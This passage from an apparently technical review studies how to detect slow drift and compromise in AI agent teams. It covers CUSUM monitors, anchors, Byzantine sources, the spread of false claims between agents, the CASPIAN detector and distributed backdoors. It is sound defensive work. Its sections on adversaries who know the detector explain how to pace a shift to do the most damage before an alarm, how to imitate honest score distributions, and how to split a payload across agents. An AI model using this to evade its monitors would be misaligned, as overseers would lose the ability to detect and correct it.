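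*Who Drifted* tested a different rule, which calls the strong judge more often as evidence from that judge accumulates. The sampling probability rises from a minimum towards 1 as the bettor's capital approaches the alarm threshold. The next table shows the results for a decline confined to one topic and one criterion, excluding the cost of anchors.

| Use of the strong judge | Cost compared with judging everything | Declines missed | Median delay when detected, in outputs |
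|---|---|---|---|
| Rising from a minimum of 10% | 28% | 53% | 706 |
| Fixed at 20% | 33% | 50% | about 660 |
| Fixed at 30% | 43% | 28% | about 585 |
| Every output | 100% | 2% | 327 |

The rising rate saved only a little money compared with a fixed rate of 20%. One reason may be that capital grows exponentially, while the sampling probability rises only linearly with capital. With a threshold of 300, a capital of 30 is 60% of the way there on a logarithmic scale, but the probability has risen only from 10% to 19%.

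Using the cheap judge's score to decide when to call the strong judge worked worse. The cheap judge couldn't detect this decline, and calling the strong judge whenever the cheap score came close to the acceptable limit cost 87–89% as much as judging everything. Defenders should use a cheap score to trigger costly checks only if they have evidence that it responds to the attacks in question. Otherwise, regular checks at a fixed minimum rate are safer.

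For the purchasing company, running a strong judge on one summary a day costs less than a dollar a year. Having a person compare the summary with its source documents is more expensive. Checking 10% of the summaries this way would mean about 36 comparisons a year, and more when evidence of drift began to rise.

### The limits of anchors

A compromised agent may recognize anchors and answer them honestly. With 200 anchors and one check every five messages, each anchor recurs about once every 1,000 messages, so an agent with a long memory could notice the repetition. The judge study did not test this problem, because a version update gives a judge no reason to treat anchors differently. The defender can write new anchors that look like ordinary work and use them in secret, random checks, but each new anchor needs a trusted answer.

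Anchors also cover few topics. An adversary might favor supplier A only for one type of component. If that affects one anchor in ten, the average shift over all anchors is a tenth as large, and the evidence per anchor falls to about a hundredth. Tracking evidence separately for each topic avoids this dilution, but leaves fewer anchors per topic and requires a higher threshold. In *Who Drifted*, when the strong judge sampled 30% of outputs, the main monitor tracked topics separately and detected a mild decline in one topic in 72% of runs, while a version that pooled all topics never detected it.

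The trusted answers can become outdated as well. If the company starts to care more about carbon emissions than price, an old trusted summary is no longer a good standard. *Who Drifted* suggests relabeling anchors periodically, but relabeling can also let drift into the baseline. People should write the new answers without relying on the agent, and the company should keep some old anchors alongside the new ones.

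Many questions have no trusted answer. Nobody knows which supplier will be the most reliable next year, and experts may disagree about how favorable a fair summary should be. A defender can still test for consistency. The company could give the agent invented documents about two suppliers, swap the names, and check whether the agent's preference follows the evidence or the name. This would reveal a bias towards a particular name even if nobody knows which supplier is better. It would not reveal a bias towards something a supplier really offers, such as a long warranty, because that preference would follow the evidence, as an honest one should.

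## Adversaries who know the detector

An adversary who knows something about the monitor can choose the drift that does the most harm before triggering an alarm. The advantage depends on what the adversary knows, how long it can wait, and whether very small deviations do any harm.

### What each piece of knowledge is worth

An adversary that knows only γ can work out how patient to be. It chooses the distribution of its scores, but individual scores still vary by chance.

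Knowing which statistic is monitored helps an adversary more, because it can then cause harm in ways that statistic doesn't measure. For example, it can leave out information, which a tone score can't detect. An adversary can exploit the same kind of gap by writing hostile messages whose embeddings stay close to those of honest ones.

An adversary who also knows which attack the CUSUM was designed to find can keep the running total from rising on average. *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang, 2018) shows that this requires the hostile distribution to be at least as close to the honest one as to the expected attack, measured by KL divergence. For bell curves of equal width, the adversary can shift the mean by no more than the allowance.

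Kurt and colleagues point out that an attacker on a power grid can control the CUSUM statistic only on average, because the measurements are noisy. With text, an adversary who has a copy of the scoring model may be able to compute a message's exact score before sending it. A stream of messages that all score 0.25 would never raise an alarm in a CUSUM with an allowance of 0.25. But honest scores vary, so a second monitor that tracked the spread of scores would detect such a stream within a few messages. To evade both monitors, the adversary would have to imitate the whole distribution of honest scores. If the baseline is adaptive, the adversary can also try to shift it.

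### How slow is slow enough

Ramtin and colleagues (2025) work out what an adversary who knows only γ can do. A shift of μ takes roughly 1/μ² messages to stand out from noise. If that number is far below γ, the monitor usually catches the attack long before a false alarm would be due. If it is close to γ, noise sets off the alarm about as soon as the attack does. The dividing line is therefore a shift of around 1/√γ.

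Ramtin and colleagues use the Brownian formulas to find the delay on either side of this line.

| What happens to γμ² as γ grows | Detection delay for large γ |
|---|---|
| It grows without limit | About (2/μ²) ln(γμ²) |
| It approaches a positive constant | A fixed fraction of γ |
| It shrinks to zero | About γ |

A shift that doesn't depend on γ falls in the first row, where the delay grows with ln γ. A shift of exactly 1/√γ falls in the second row, where the delay is 0.563γ. In the third row, the alarm comes hardly any sooner than it would with an honest agent.

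These formulas are only approximate for separate messages, because CUSUM's total usually jumps past the threshold instead of landing on it. Ramtin and colleagues (2026) prove that the average jump past the threshold approaches zero as the shift shrinks, for both normal and exponential distributions, so the formulas hold in the limit.

The 2026 paper also states the result in terms of evidence. An attack is covert if γ times the KL divergence per message stays bounded as γ grows. This condition covers attacks that change the spread of the scores but not their average. For example, if honest scores have a variance of 1, an attack can raise it by an amount of order 1/√γ and stay covert.

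### The most damaging pace

Ramtin and colleagues define damage as the shift multiplied by the average detection delay, which gives the total push on the receiving agent before the alarm. The next table uses the exact Brownian formulas with γ = 10,000. All damage figures in this section are illustrative calculations of this kind, measured in standard deviations of the score and summed over messages.

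| Shift | Delay, in messages | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49 | 25 |
| 0.1 | 605 | 61 |
| 0.03 | 2,556 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 5,637 | 56 |
| 0.001 | 9,365 | 9 |

At first, a smaller shift does more damage, because the detection delay grows faster than the shift shrinks. But the average delay can't exceed γ, the average time before noise alone sets off the alarm. Once the delay gets close to that limit, a smaller shift does less damage.

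Ramtin and colleagues prove that the peak damage is of order √γ. In the exact formulas, it is about 0.77√γ and occurs at a shift of about 3.3/√γ. The alarm then comes after about 0.23γ messages. For a γ of 10,000, the most damaging shift is 0.033, which does 77 units of damage in about 2,330 messages.

Making false alarms 100 times rarer therefore lets an adversary who picks the best pace do ten times as much damage. If the adversary kept to a fixed shift of 0.5, the damage would rise only from 25 to 43. The tenfold damage takes 100 times as many messages, about 233,000 when γ is 1,000,000, so the harm per message falls to a tenth.

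Whether an adversary can wait that long depends on the traffic. A team that exchanges thousands of messages an hour sends 2,330 in about an hour, while a supplier that sends one summary a day would need more than six years to send that many.

The purchasing company still has some reason to reconsider its choice of γ. Raising γ from 365 days to 10,000 added only 25 days of delay against a steady tilt of 0.5. But the best-paced attack does about 15 units of damage in 85 days when γ is 365, while an attack paced for a single year could do up to about 52 when γ is 10,000. The company would have to weigh the possible extra damage against getting one false alarm in 27 years instead of one a year.

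People who hide messages in noise face a similar limit. Bouette, Luzzi and Wang (2024), in *Covert Communication Over Additive-Noise Channels*, study the square-root law, under which the amount of information a sender can hide grows only with the square root of the transmission's length. They note that the law may fail when the eavesdropper is uncertain about the distribution of the noise.

That exception matters for AI agents because honest change makes the baseline uncertain. As with the nuisance changes discussed earlier, an attack that exactly imitates a change the monitor tolerates produces no evidence. Its damage therefore grows in proportion to time, and no limit of order √γ applies.

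### Assumptions that favor the defender

In the damage table, the CUSUM is designed for the exact shift the adversary chose. A real defender has to choose the design first, and an adversary who knows the design can then pick a shift it handles badly. The next table shows the most damage that any constant shift can do in each case.

| Shift the CUSUM is designed for | Most damage, γ = 10,000 | Most damage, γ = 1,000,000 |
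|---|---|---|
| The adversary's actual shift | 77 | 768 |
| 0.1 | 89 | 2,890 |
| 0.5 | 185 | 9,550 |

When γ is 10,000, a detector designed for a shift of 0.1 performs nearly as well as if the defender knew the actual shift. But if the defender makes false alarms 100 times rarer and keeps the detector designed for 0.5, the possible damage grows about fiftyfold instead of tenfold. A defender who raises γ should therefore also design for a smaller shift.

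Assuming that scores are independent also favors the defender. If neighboring scores have a correlation of 0.5, the value used earlier, the peak damage rises from 77 to about 133, even if the defender raises the threshold to keep γ at 10,000.

The calculation also treats the first alarm as the end of the attack. But when most alarms are false, an investigator may dismiss a real one. If investigators confirm only half of the real alarms and the monitor restarts from zero after each dismissal, the expected damage doubles.

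The shift is constant in this model, but an adversary who attacks intermittently can delay CUSUM's detection further, because the running total tends to fall during the pauses.

### When small deviations do little harm

Assuming that damage is proportional to the shift can understate or overstate how fast peak damage grows as false alarms become rarer. Ramtin and colleagues also consider harm per message that grows with the shift raised to a power *p* between 0 and 2. Total damage then peaks at order γ^(1 − *p*/2), which is √γ in the proportional case, where *p* is 1. If *p* is 1.5, making false alarms 100 times rarer raises the peak only about threefold. The same change raises it about 32 times if *p* is 0.5, because even tiny shifts then do considerable harm.

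The theorem doesn't cover *p* = 2, but the Brownian formulas do. In that case, the adversary no longer gains by keeping the shift small. With a γ of 10,000, the squared shift times the delay is 12 for a shift of 0.5 and only 0.6 for a shift of 0.01.

The company's loss may be close to this last case. Suppose the planning agent orders from whichever supplier looks better. A small tilt towards A changes the order only when A is slightly worse than its rival. The chance of this is roughly proportional to the tilt, and so is the average loss when it happens, because a smaller tilt changes the order only when the suppliers are more closely matched. The company's expected loss therefore grows with the square of the tilt, while the number of extra orders A wins grows in proportion to it. An adversary working for A would still benefit from patience, although each wrong order would cost the company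 little.

This reasoning fails if a wrong choice is harmful even when the scores are close, for example if A's parts have a safety defect that the scores don't reflect.

Tilts below some minimum size may also have no effect. If tilts below 0.5 never change an order, the adversary's best choice is 0.5, and the damage is 25 when γ is 10,000 and 43 when γ is 1,000,000. The damage then grows only with ln γ. However, a planning agent that stores every summary may accumulate biases that are harmless individually, so a defender should test whether such a minimum exists before relying on it.

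### Detection as a game

*Quickest Detection of Adversarial Attacks Against Correlated Equilibria* (Kazari, Kanellopoulos and Dán, 2025) includes a minimum harm in a game between an attacker and a defender. Several players repeatedly choose actions on a mediator's advice, much as drivers follow a navigation app. The mediator draws the advice from a known distribution, and no player can gain by ignoring it as long as the others follow it, an arrangement called a correlated equilibrium.

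The attacker takes over the mediator and changes the distribution to hurt one player. It chooses when to start and what distribution to use to maximize the player's cost, which includes payoffs lost during the attack and a penalty for a false alarm. The player sees only its own payoffs and chooses a stopping rule, which determines when to raise the alarm, to minimize that cost.

Kazari and colleagues note that the attacker might prefer to cause an infinitesimal loss per round in an extremely long attack. They rule this out by requiring an average loss of at least ε per round, on the grounds that real games have a finite horizon.

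The attacker then wants the largest loss for a given amount of evidence. If π(*u*) is the honest probability of a payoff *u*, the best hostile distribution is

τ(*u*) ∝ π(*u*) e^(−θ*u*),

where a larger θ makes the attack stronger. The formula makes every payoff less likely in proportion to e^(θ*u*), so probability moves smoothly from high payoffs to low ones. For a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, it simply lowers the average by θ and leaves the spread unchanged. The constant shifts in the damage table are therefore an efficient way to do harm for a given amount of evidence per message.

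The defender doesn't know θ, so Kazari and colleagues use a generalized CUSUM to find the best-supported starting point and θ. They run an ordinary CUSUM for the weakest allowed attack and check whether the sum of recent payoffs over windows of various lengths has fallen too low. For every θ in the allowed range, the delay grows like ln γ divided by the KL divergence, which to first order is as good as knowing θ in advance.

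When false alarms are very heavily penalized, the attacker's best guaranteed result comes from the weakest allowed attack. The generalized CUSUM is also the defender's best rule in that limit, if the attack belongs to the assumed family of distributions. Kazari and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who knows the defender is using this rule might do more harm with a distribution outside the family, so their guarantee doesn't cover a fully informed adversary.

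They tested the rule on an extended version of Chicken, a two-player game, in which the victim's normal payoff was 6.08 per round and an attack had to reduce it by at least 0.5 per round. With 50,000 rounds between false alarms, the most harmful attack they tried was detected after about 500 rounds, by which time the victim had lost less than 250. The rule also limited losses in a 528-player traffic game on a model of the Sioux Falls road network, although the honest distribution there was only an approximation.

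*How to detect a salami slicer* (2020) studies a related game in which the defender doesn't know whether it has an opponent. This is closer to the company's situation, since most research agents are presumably honest.

### Running detectors with different weaknesses

Urbina, Cardenas and colleagues (2016), in *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, propose judging detectors by how much damage an undetected attacker can do at a given false alarm rate. By this standard, a detector that is usually slower than the existing one can still be worth adding if it catches the attacks that would otherwise do the most damage. Urbina and colleagues report that a suitable combination of detectors reduced the impact of stealthy attacks in several cases, both in simulations and on real control systems.

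Kurt and colleagues tested a combination of three detectors on a simulated power grid with 23 meters. The main one was a CUSUM that re-estimated the attack at every step but assumed a minimum attack size. The second, a Shewhart-type test, checked for strong evidence in a single step. The third, which needed no model of the attack, checked whether the last 80 values of a summary of the prediction errors still fitted the honest distribution.

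In one experiment, the combination reduced the average delay for the smallest attack size from 48 steps to 39, with a false alarm about every 15,000 steps in both cases. Against larger attacks of the same kind, the CUSUM alone was slightly faster, because the extra detectors added false alarms, so the combined system needed higher thresholds to compensate.

The added delay is small for moderate shifts. If three detectors raise false alarms independently, each needs a γ of about 30,000 to keep the combined γ at 10,000. For a CUSUM designed for a shift of 0.5, the higher γ adds about nine messages to the delay. But for an attack that only the CUSUM can detect, the peak damage rises from 77 to 133. Adding detectors that measure nearly the same thing could therefore leave the defender worse off.

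### Secret random checks

In physical watermarking, the controller of an industrial plant adds a small, secret random signal to its commands. Real sensor readings respond to the signal, but fake ones don't, even if the attacker knows how large the signal usually is.

*Quickest Detection of Deception Attacks in Networked Control Systems with Physical Watermarking* (Naha, Teixeira and colleagues, 2021) combines physical watermarking with CUSUM. The attacker knows the plant's design and replaces the sensor readings with statistically similar fakes. The detector compares the controller's prediction errors with the secret watermark signal. The controller's predictions already account for the signal, so the errors are uncorrelated with it when the readings are real. Fake readings don't contain the predicted response to the signal, so the errors become correlated with it.

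In their formula for a plant with one sensor output, the watermark adds a fixed amount of evidence per step, proportional to the watermark's power, however well the fake readings imitate real ones. The detection delay therefore stays proportional to ln γ.

Watermarking makes control less precise, and the loss of precision grows in proportion to the watermark's power. Good design greatly reduces this loss. In one simulated plant, a test that ignored the values of the secret signal needed a watermark that caused about 64% more loss to achieve the same detection delay. Giving every input an equally strong watermark caused more than four times as much loss as the best design.

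For text, the company could run the name-swapping test described earlier on the research agent's real documents, on random days that it keeps secret. It would swap the names back before the planning agent reads the summary. This would soon expose an agent that ignored its documents. But a compromised agent that followed the documents and only slightly favoured the name A would respond to most swaps correctly. The evidence would still be μ²/2 per message, so the watermark's main advantage would be lost.

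Swapping the suppliers' names would still separate a bias towards the name A from a real improvement in A's deliveries, because the effect of a real improvement would average out over the swaps. The method would fail if the agent recognized the suppliers from other details, and any mistake in swapping the names back would mislead the planning agent.

Random audits against independent records can also prevent an adversary from doing more damage by working slowly. Suppose the chance that an audit catches a tilted summary is proportional to the tilt, because a stronger tilt requires more omissions. Halving the tilt then doubles the average time until an audit catches it, so the average total damage stays the same. With CUSUM, a smaller tilt can do more total damage before detection because the evidence depends on the square of the tilt. If the company audits 1% of summaries and an audit catches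 a tilt of 1 half the time, the average damage before discovery is at most about 200. This is little better than a CUSUM with a γ of 10,000, but far below the peak of 768 when γ is 1,000,000.

### Limiting influence and returning to a trusted state

The defender can also reduce the harm from an undetected attack. If the planning agent gives the research agent's reports a quarter of their usual weight, and damage is proportional to influence, peak damage falls from 77 to about 19. However, honest reports from that agent also count for less, which matters most when it has information that no other agent has. In Anthropic's hiring experiments, groups had to combine facts that different members held, so a strict limit on one member's influence could lead such groups to worse choices even without an attack.

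Limiting the influence of each message does little against slow drift, because each hostile message has only a small effect. The limit should apply to accumulated change. For example, the company could require human approval before supplier A's share of orders moves by more than five percentage points in a quarter. A genuine improvement by A would then take longer to affect orders, unless someone approved the change.

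Another option is to restore the agent's instructions, memory and tools periodically from a trusted copy. Kazari and colleagues show why a fixed horizon helps. If their game lasts 500 rounds, an attack that reduces the victim's earnings by less than 0.5 per round can reduce them by at most 250 in total, about 8% of the normal amount, even if nobody detects it.

The next table shows upper limits on the damage from one attack, assuming that a reset removes the adversary, the shift is constant, and the CUSUM is designed for that shift.

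| Resets | γ = 10,000 | γ = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 768 |
| Every 500 messages | 57 | 94 |
| Every 200 messages | 42 | 63 |

Resets help most when γ is large, because they prevent the very long attacks that make patience worthwhile for the adversary. With resets, the defender cares less about the average detection delay than about the chance of missing an attack before the next reset. *Quickest Change Detection in the Presence of Transient Adversarial Attacks* (2022) studies a related problem, in which an adversary with limited resources tries to hide from a Shewhart chart.

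These limits apply only if the reset removes the adversary's access. An adversary that plants false documents among the agent's sources can start again the next day, and the total damage can keep growing. Resets also erase any legitimate information the agent has learned since the clean copy was made. The company could review recent memories and restore the useful ones, but it could also restore hostile content by mistake.

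The clean copy must also be older than the attack. At the most damaging pace with a γ of 10,000, the alarm comes on average 2,330 messages after the attack begins, so a copy from the previous 1,000 messages would probably already be compromised. CUSUM's last low point gives only a rough estimate of when such a small shift began, so the company should keep several old copies and restore one from well before the estimated start.

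## Detection across a network of agents

Someone has to identify a compromised agent before a defender can restore it from a clean copy. The defender can monitor each agent separately or the team as a whole. The better choice depends on how many agents change, and that number can grow as hostile content spreads from one agent to the rest.

### One detector per agent or one for the team

Suppose 50 agents each send one message per round, and the defender accepts one false alarm in 10,000 rounds. If every agent has its own CUSUM and false alarms are independent, each CUSUM needs a mean time to false alarm γ of 500,000 messages. When one agent's score shifts by half a standard deviation, the Brownian formulas then give a detection delay of about 80 messages. A single agent with the whole false-alarm budget to itself would need about 49. (These figures, and the other delays in this section that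 no source is named for, are illustrative calculations.)

This added delay grows slowly with the number of agents, because the threshold depends on the logarithm of γ. With 1,000 agents, the delay would be about 104 messages. The added delay is larger for slow drift. For a shift of 0.1, going from one agent to 50 raises the delay from 605 messages to about 1,370.

Alternatively, the defender can average the 50 scores in each round and run one CUSUM on the average. Averaging shrinks the noise by a factor of √50, or about seven. If all 50 agents shift by 0.5, the average moves by 3.5 of its own standard deviations, and the CUSUM detects the shift almost at once. If only one agent shifts, the average moves by just 0.07 standard deviations, because the other 49 scores dilute the signal. The next table gives rough delays in rounds, assuming the pooled detector is designed for the number of agents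 that actually shift.

| Agents that shift by 0.5 | 50 separate detectors | One detector on the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 970 |
| 8 | 40 | 40 |
| 50 | 30 | 2 |

Pooling works better once more than about eight of the 50 agents shift together. Its advantage shrinks when honest agents' scores rise and fall together, as they would if the agents read the same documents. If every pair of agents' scores has a correlation of 0.1, the average of 50 agents is about as precise as the average of eight or nine independent ones, and the delay grows from two rounds to about eight.

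*Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (Fellouris, Bayraktar and Lai, 2016) analyzes a compromise method that runs one CUSUM per source and raises an alarm when the sum of their totals reaches a threshold. For large γ, it is as fast to first order as a detector that knows in advance which sources will change. But with 50 agents and a γ of 10,000, chance fluctuations in the honest agents' totals can add up to about 50 on average. The threshold that guarantees this γ is about 82, and detecting one agent that shifts by 0.5 would then take more than 200 messages.

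Running the separate detectors and the pooled one side by side is simpler. Splitting the false-alarm budget equally between the two approaches slows the separate detectors by only about six messages.

### When some of the sources lie

A defender can also ask several agents to report on a possible change. For example, seven agents could each ask the research agent different questions and report how strongly its answers favor supplier A. Some of the seven may be compromised. Engineers call such agents Byzantine, after a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan even though some are traitors.

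A single dishonest source can ruin a CUSUM that pools all the reports. Bayraktar and Lai (2013), in *Byzantine Fault Tolerant Distributed Quickest Change Detection*, consider a source that reports a strong change when nothing has happened. The pooled total then climbs steadily to any threshold, so the defender can keep false alarms rare only by setting the threshold extremely high. In their formulas, the worst-case detection delay is then more than a third of γ, the required average time before a false alarm. If γ is 10,000 messages, the delay is over 3,300 messages, however many honest sources there are.

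Their remedy is to run a separate CUSUM for each source, ignore the first alarm and act on the second. A single liar can no longer cause a false alarm, and the delay again grows only with the logarithm of γ. With up to *M* possible liars, the defender waits for *M* + 1 alarms. Fewer than half of the sources can be liars, because otherwise they could prevent an alarm by staying silent.

Waiting for *M* + 1 alarms wastes evidence when many honest sources observe the change, because each must still reach the threshold by itself. Fellouris and colleagues therefore propose Low-Sum-CUSUM, which drops the *M* highest CUSUM totals in each round, adds the rest, and raises an alarm when the sum reaches a threshold.

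Dropping the highest totals limits what a liar can do in either direction. If liars report a false change, the rule drops their totals, or drops honest totals that are at least as high. If liars report that all is well during a real change, the rule drops the *M* honest sources with the most evidence and keeps the other honest ones. When *B* honest sources see the change, the worst-case delay for large γ is about

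ln γ / ((*B* − *M*) *D*),

where *D* is the KL divergence per report. The rule needs more than *M* honest sources to see the change. The next table applies the formula to seven sources, with a shift of 0.5 and a γ of 10,000. It assumes that every honest source sees the change.

| Liars | Honest sources | Delay if the defender knew the liars | Delay with Low-Sum-CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 11 | 11 |
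| 1 | 6 | 12 | 15 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 4 | 18 | 74 |

One liar among seven sources adds little delay, but three remove nearly all the benefit of having several sources. Fellouris and colleagues prove that waiting for *M* + 1 alarms works better when honest sources outnumber liars by just one, as in the second case. In their simulations with one liar and five honest sources, Low-Sum-CUSUM was the fastest rule they tried. They conjecture but do not prove that no rule can beat its delay to first order.

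The guarantee holds even if the liars know exactly when the change happens and what every honest source observes. But it assumes that honest sources are independent of one another and that the liars cannot influence them. Seven agents that all score the same summary share its random variation, so their reports are far from independent. And if agents read one another's messages, a liar can change what the honest ones report.

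### How hostile content spreads through honest agents

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, model how a single false claim spreads through a team. Let *s*ᵢ(*t*) be the probability that agent *i* relies on the claim in round *t*. An agent that holds the claim drops it with probability *r* in each round, and a message from a colleague who holds it persuades a reader with probability *q*. Then

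*s*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = (1 − *r*) *s*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *s*ᵢ(*t*)) [1 − ∏ (1 − *q* *s*ⱼ(*t*))],

where the product runs over the colleagues *j* whose messages agent *i* reads. The bracket is the chance that at least one of them persuades it.

While few agents hold the claim, it spreads if *q*ρ > *r*, where ρ is the spectral radius of the network, a measure of how strongly its links multiply what passes along them. In a team where every agent reads every other agent's messages, ρ is one less than the number of agents.

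For decentralized teams, Xie and colleagues estimated *q* at 0.37 and *r* at 0.025. With these values, the expected number of believers in a fully connected team of five would at first grow about 2.5-fold per round. To stop the growth without raising *r*, the defender would have to reduce *q* below 0.01.

A network can meet the condition and still spread a false claim. For example, a one-way chain of agents has a spectral radius of zero, but a false claim can still travel from the first agent to the last. Xie and colleagues describe their risk measure as a heuristic, not a deployment guarantee.

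The experiments used six common frameworks for building agent teams. The researchers gave the first agent a plausible but outdated notice and counted how many agents came to rely on it. In five of the six frameworks, every agent did, even though some teams included reviewers.

In teams with a central coordinator, a claim spread much further when it started with the coordinator than when it started with a worker. In the framework LangGraph, 100% of agents adopted a claim that started with the coordinator, but only 9.7% adopted one that started with a worker. In CrewAI, the figures were 100% and 15.9%. A defender with a limited budget should therefore watch coordinators most closely.

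Which detector works better depends on whether the bias spreads between agents. If honest agents copy part of the compromised agent's bias, the contrast shrinks for a monitor that compares each agent with its colleagues. Zhang and colleagues measured this kind of fading within three rounds of discussion. But the signal grows for a pooled detector with a fixed baseline, since the whole team has moved. The next table shows rough detection delays for the team of 50 when one agent shifts by 0.5 and the others copy a fixed share of that shift.

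| Share of the shift that colleagues copy | Each agent compared with its colleagues | Team average, fixed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 970 |
| 20% | 120 | 24 |
| 80% | 1,370 | 2 |

Copying therefore makes it easy to detect that the team has been corrupted but hard to find the source. The pooled alarm is also hard to interpret, because a real improvement in supplier A's deliveries would move every honest agent the same way.

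Waiting until the team has drifted also lets contaminated work accumulate. In one test by Xie and colleagues, a correction at step 2 came after one round of contaminated work, while one at step 6 came after almost four. They therefore built a filter that splits each message into separate claims and compares them with claims it has already confirmed. The filter returns contradicted claims to the agent that wrote them and, depending on its settings, checks uncertain ones against outside evidence.

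Across three frameworks, the filter kept the false claim out of the final result in 89% to 94% of runs on average, depending on how strict its checks were. In the worst combination of framework and attack, it did so in only 58% of runs. Asking agents to review their own work kept the claim out in 32% of runs.

When Xie and colleagues left detection on but turned off blocking, only 3% of runs ended clean, about the same as with no defense. The filter targets individual false claims, so it would probably miss a supplier summary that misleads by omission.

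### When corrections arrive late

Correcting a team can create problems of its own if the corrections rest on old information. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studies a model in which agents move towards their neighbors' beliefs while a verifier pushes them towards the truth. The verifier reacts to the error as it was *d* rounds ago. In the simplest limiting case, the error *x* follows

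*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ − *k* *x*ₜ₋*d*,

where *k* is the strength of the correction. If *k* is large, the verifier keeps pushing after the error has gone, and the belief overshoots in the other direction. The error dies out only if

*k* < 2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2)).

The verifier can safely correct by up to 2 times the estimated error per round if the correction is immediate. This limit falls to 1 times the estimated error with a delay of one round, 0.62 with two rounds and 0.28 with five. If a monitor's estimate of a slow drift were 50 rounds old, the verifier could safely remove only about 3% of the estimated error per round. Under this model, restoring an agent once from a clean copy is safer than repeatedly applying strong corrections.

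Evidence that language models behave this way is limited. Itkin had agents debate eight numerical questions while an outside program calculated delayed corrections, which the prompt told the agents to follow. For Qwen3.6-35B, the error varied 4.8 times as much with a delay of five rounds as with none. The increase was statistically significant for five of the six models tested. Because the experiment imposed the correction rule, it shows that agents can pass on an oscillation, but not that ordinary fact-checking produces one.

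A larger study of 400 factual questions compared the same two delays, using a language model as the verifier. The results did not show whether errors varied more or less with the longer delay, largely because agents often declined to answer. If oscillations do occur in practice, they would also disturb a change detector, which could flag the team's overcorrection as a new attack.

### Monitoring influence between agents

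Hostile content can also reach an agent through shared memory or a tool's output, where a monitor that reads only messages would miss it. *CASPIAN* (Venkatesh, Isbarov and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that covers messages, memory, tools and execution.

For every pair of agents and every channel, CASPIAN estimates how much one agent's activity helps to predict what the other does next, beyond what the second agent's own history predicts. It combines these estimates into a matrix of influence. The matrix's two largest singular values, λ₁ and λ₂, measure the strength of the two main patterns in which influence flows through the team. CASPIAN goes on watch when their sum grows, λ₁ itself grows and the relative gap between them,

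*g* = 1 − λ₂/λ₁,

shrinks. Venkatesh and colleagues interpret this combination as a sign that separate streams of influence are starting to reinforce one another.

CASPIAN raises an alarm at once if the pattern has also changed abruptly or spread over several channels, and if a strong enough chain of links exists to carry the influence. Otherwise it waits about 1/*g* turns, which is five turns for a gap *g* of 0.2. It then raises an alarm if the warning signs persist for at least half that time and the pattern also changes abruptly or spreads across channels.

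Venkatesh and colleagues ran 558 attack scenarios and 169 benign ones on four frameworks. The next table compares methods on AutoGen, one of the two frameworks with more centralized interaction. The detection rates allow false alarms in 5% of benign runs.

| Method | Attacks detected | Detected within five turns | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model judge, one turn | 41.2% | 21.5% | 0.694 |
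| Language-model judge, whole run | 71.3% | not applicable | 0.811 |
| BlindGuard, which uses the message network | 64.5% | 52.1% | 0.815 |
| CASPIAN | 86.8% | 79.2% | 0.942 |

A 5% false-alarm rate on 169 benign scenarios means only about eight false alarms, so a few unusual runs could noticeably shift the threshold.

CASPIAN did worse in debates, where most influence travels through messages and the other channels add little. Its overall detection rate there was 84.2%, with an AUROC of 0.915. Venkatesh and colleagues also report debate detection rates for each benchmark and type of attack, all between 71.8% and 76.1%. Those rates can't average 84.2%, so the lower range is the more cautious estimate.

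These results provide little evidence about slow drift. The attacks described as gradual unfold over several turns, not thousands of messages. CASPIAN also looks for growth from one turn to the next and discards a suspected attack if the signs fade, whereas CUSUM can add up evidence too weak to detect in any short window. The tests also don't measure the mean time to false alarm, which a defender would need to know for a team of agents that runs continuously.

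### Harm split across several agents

An adversary can also split something harmful into parts that are harmless on their own. In *Early Detection of Distributed Backdoors in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Fernandez Arias, Mistry and colleagues (2026) tested an attack that spread four pieces of a harmful program across tool results sent to several agents. No agent held all four pieces, and the attack succeeded only if a step outside the team of agents could combine them after the run.

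Monitors that looked for bad behavior failed because the agents kept doing their tasks normally. One language-model judge caught 1% of the successful attacks. A guardrail model trained to recognize unsafe agent behavior flagged 92% of all runs, safe or not.

A simple classifier that used statistics from the run so far did much better. It flagged 99.5% of the 428 successful attacks, nearly always after the first piece had arrived, and a median of 12 steps remained in which to stop the run. It raised false alarms in about 1% of the runs that contained no pieces.

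The false-alarm rate across all safe runs was 27.6%. Those runs include 553 in which pieces arrived but the attack failed, and the two rates imply that the classifier flagged about 80% of these. A defender would probably want to know about such runs, so counting these flags as false alarms is harsh.

The detection rate was high largely because the pieces were long and looked unlike ordinary text. A classifier that saw only one tool result at a time caught between 94% and 100% of attacks. Fernandez Arias and colleagues then rewrote the recorded pieces as ordinary words and retrained the classifiers, again allowing about 1% false alarms.

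| What the classifier could use | One tool result at a time | Whole run so far |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and length | 77.8% | 65.2% |
| Wording only | 30.4% | 44.4% |

Earlier steps helped only when each piece was hard to recognize, and even then the result varied between the two tool environments. Slow drift is closer to the case where pieces are hard to recognize, because each message resembles honest ones.

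An attack split across several agents can evade separate detectors but still trigger a pooled one. Suppose each of four agents receives a piece of the attack that gives 3 units of evidence, and the alarm threshold is 9. No agent's own CUSUM raises an alarm. A CUSUM run on all the agents' messages as one stream accumulates 12 units, and it raises an alarm if the ordinary messages between the pieces subtract no more than 3. A defender worried about split attacks therefore needs at least one detector that covers the whole team's messages.

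### Finding the source

An alarm shows that something has changed, but the agent with the most suspicious score may be an honest one that repeated what it read. CASPIAN identifies the origin as the agent with the strongest outgoing influence when the warning signs first appear. This was correct in 86.0% of cases at best. CASPIAN was less accurate at identifying the agent that passed the influence on, at 65% to 73%.

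The influence that Venkatesh and colleagues call causal is a measure of how well one agent's messages predict another's. Suppose the research agent and a delivery-tracking agent both read the same false document, and the research agent reports on it first. Its messages then predict the other agent's, although neither agent influenced the other. To find out whether a message influenced another agent, a defender has to change the message and see whether that agent responds differently.

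Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DriftGuard*, do this for memories that an agent retrieves before it acts. They return the agent to its state just before an action, neutralize one memory by rewriting it without its suspected harmful content, and let the agent continue. They then compare the new run with the original and record four yes-or-no results:

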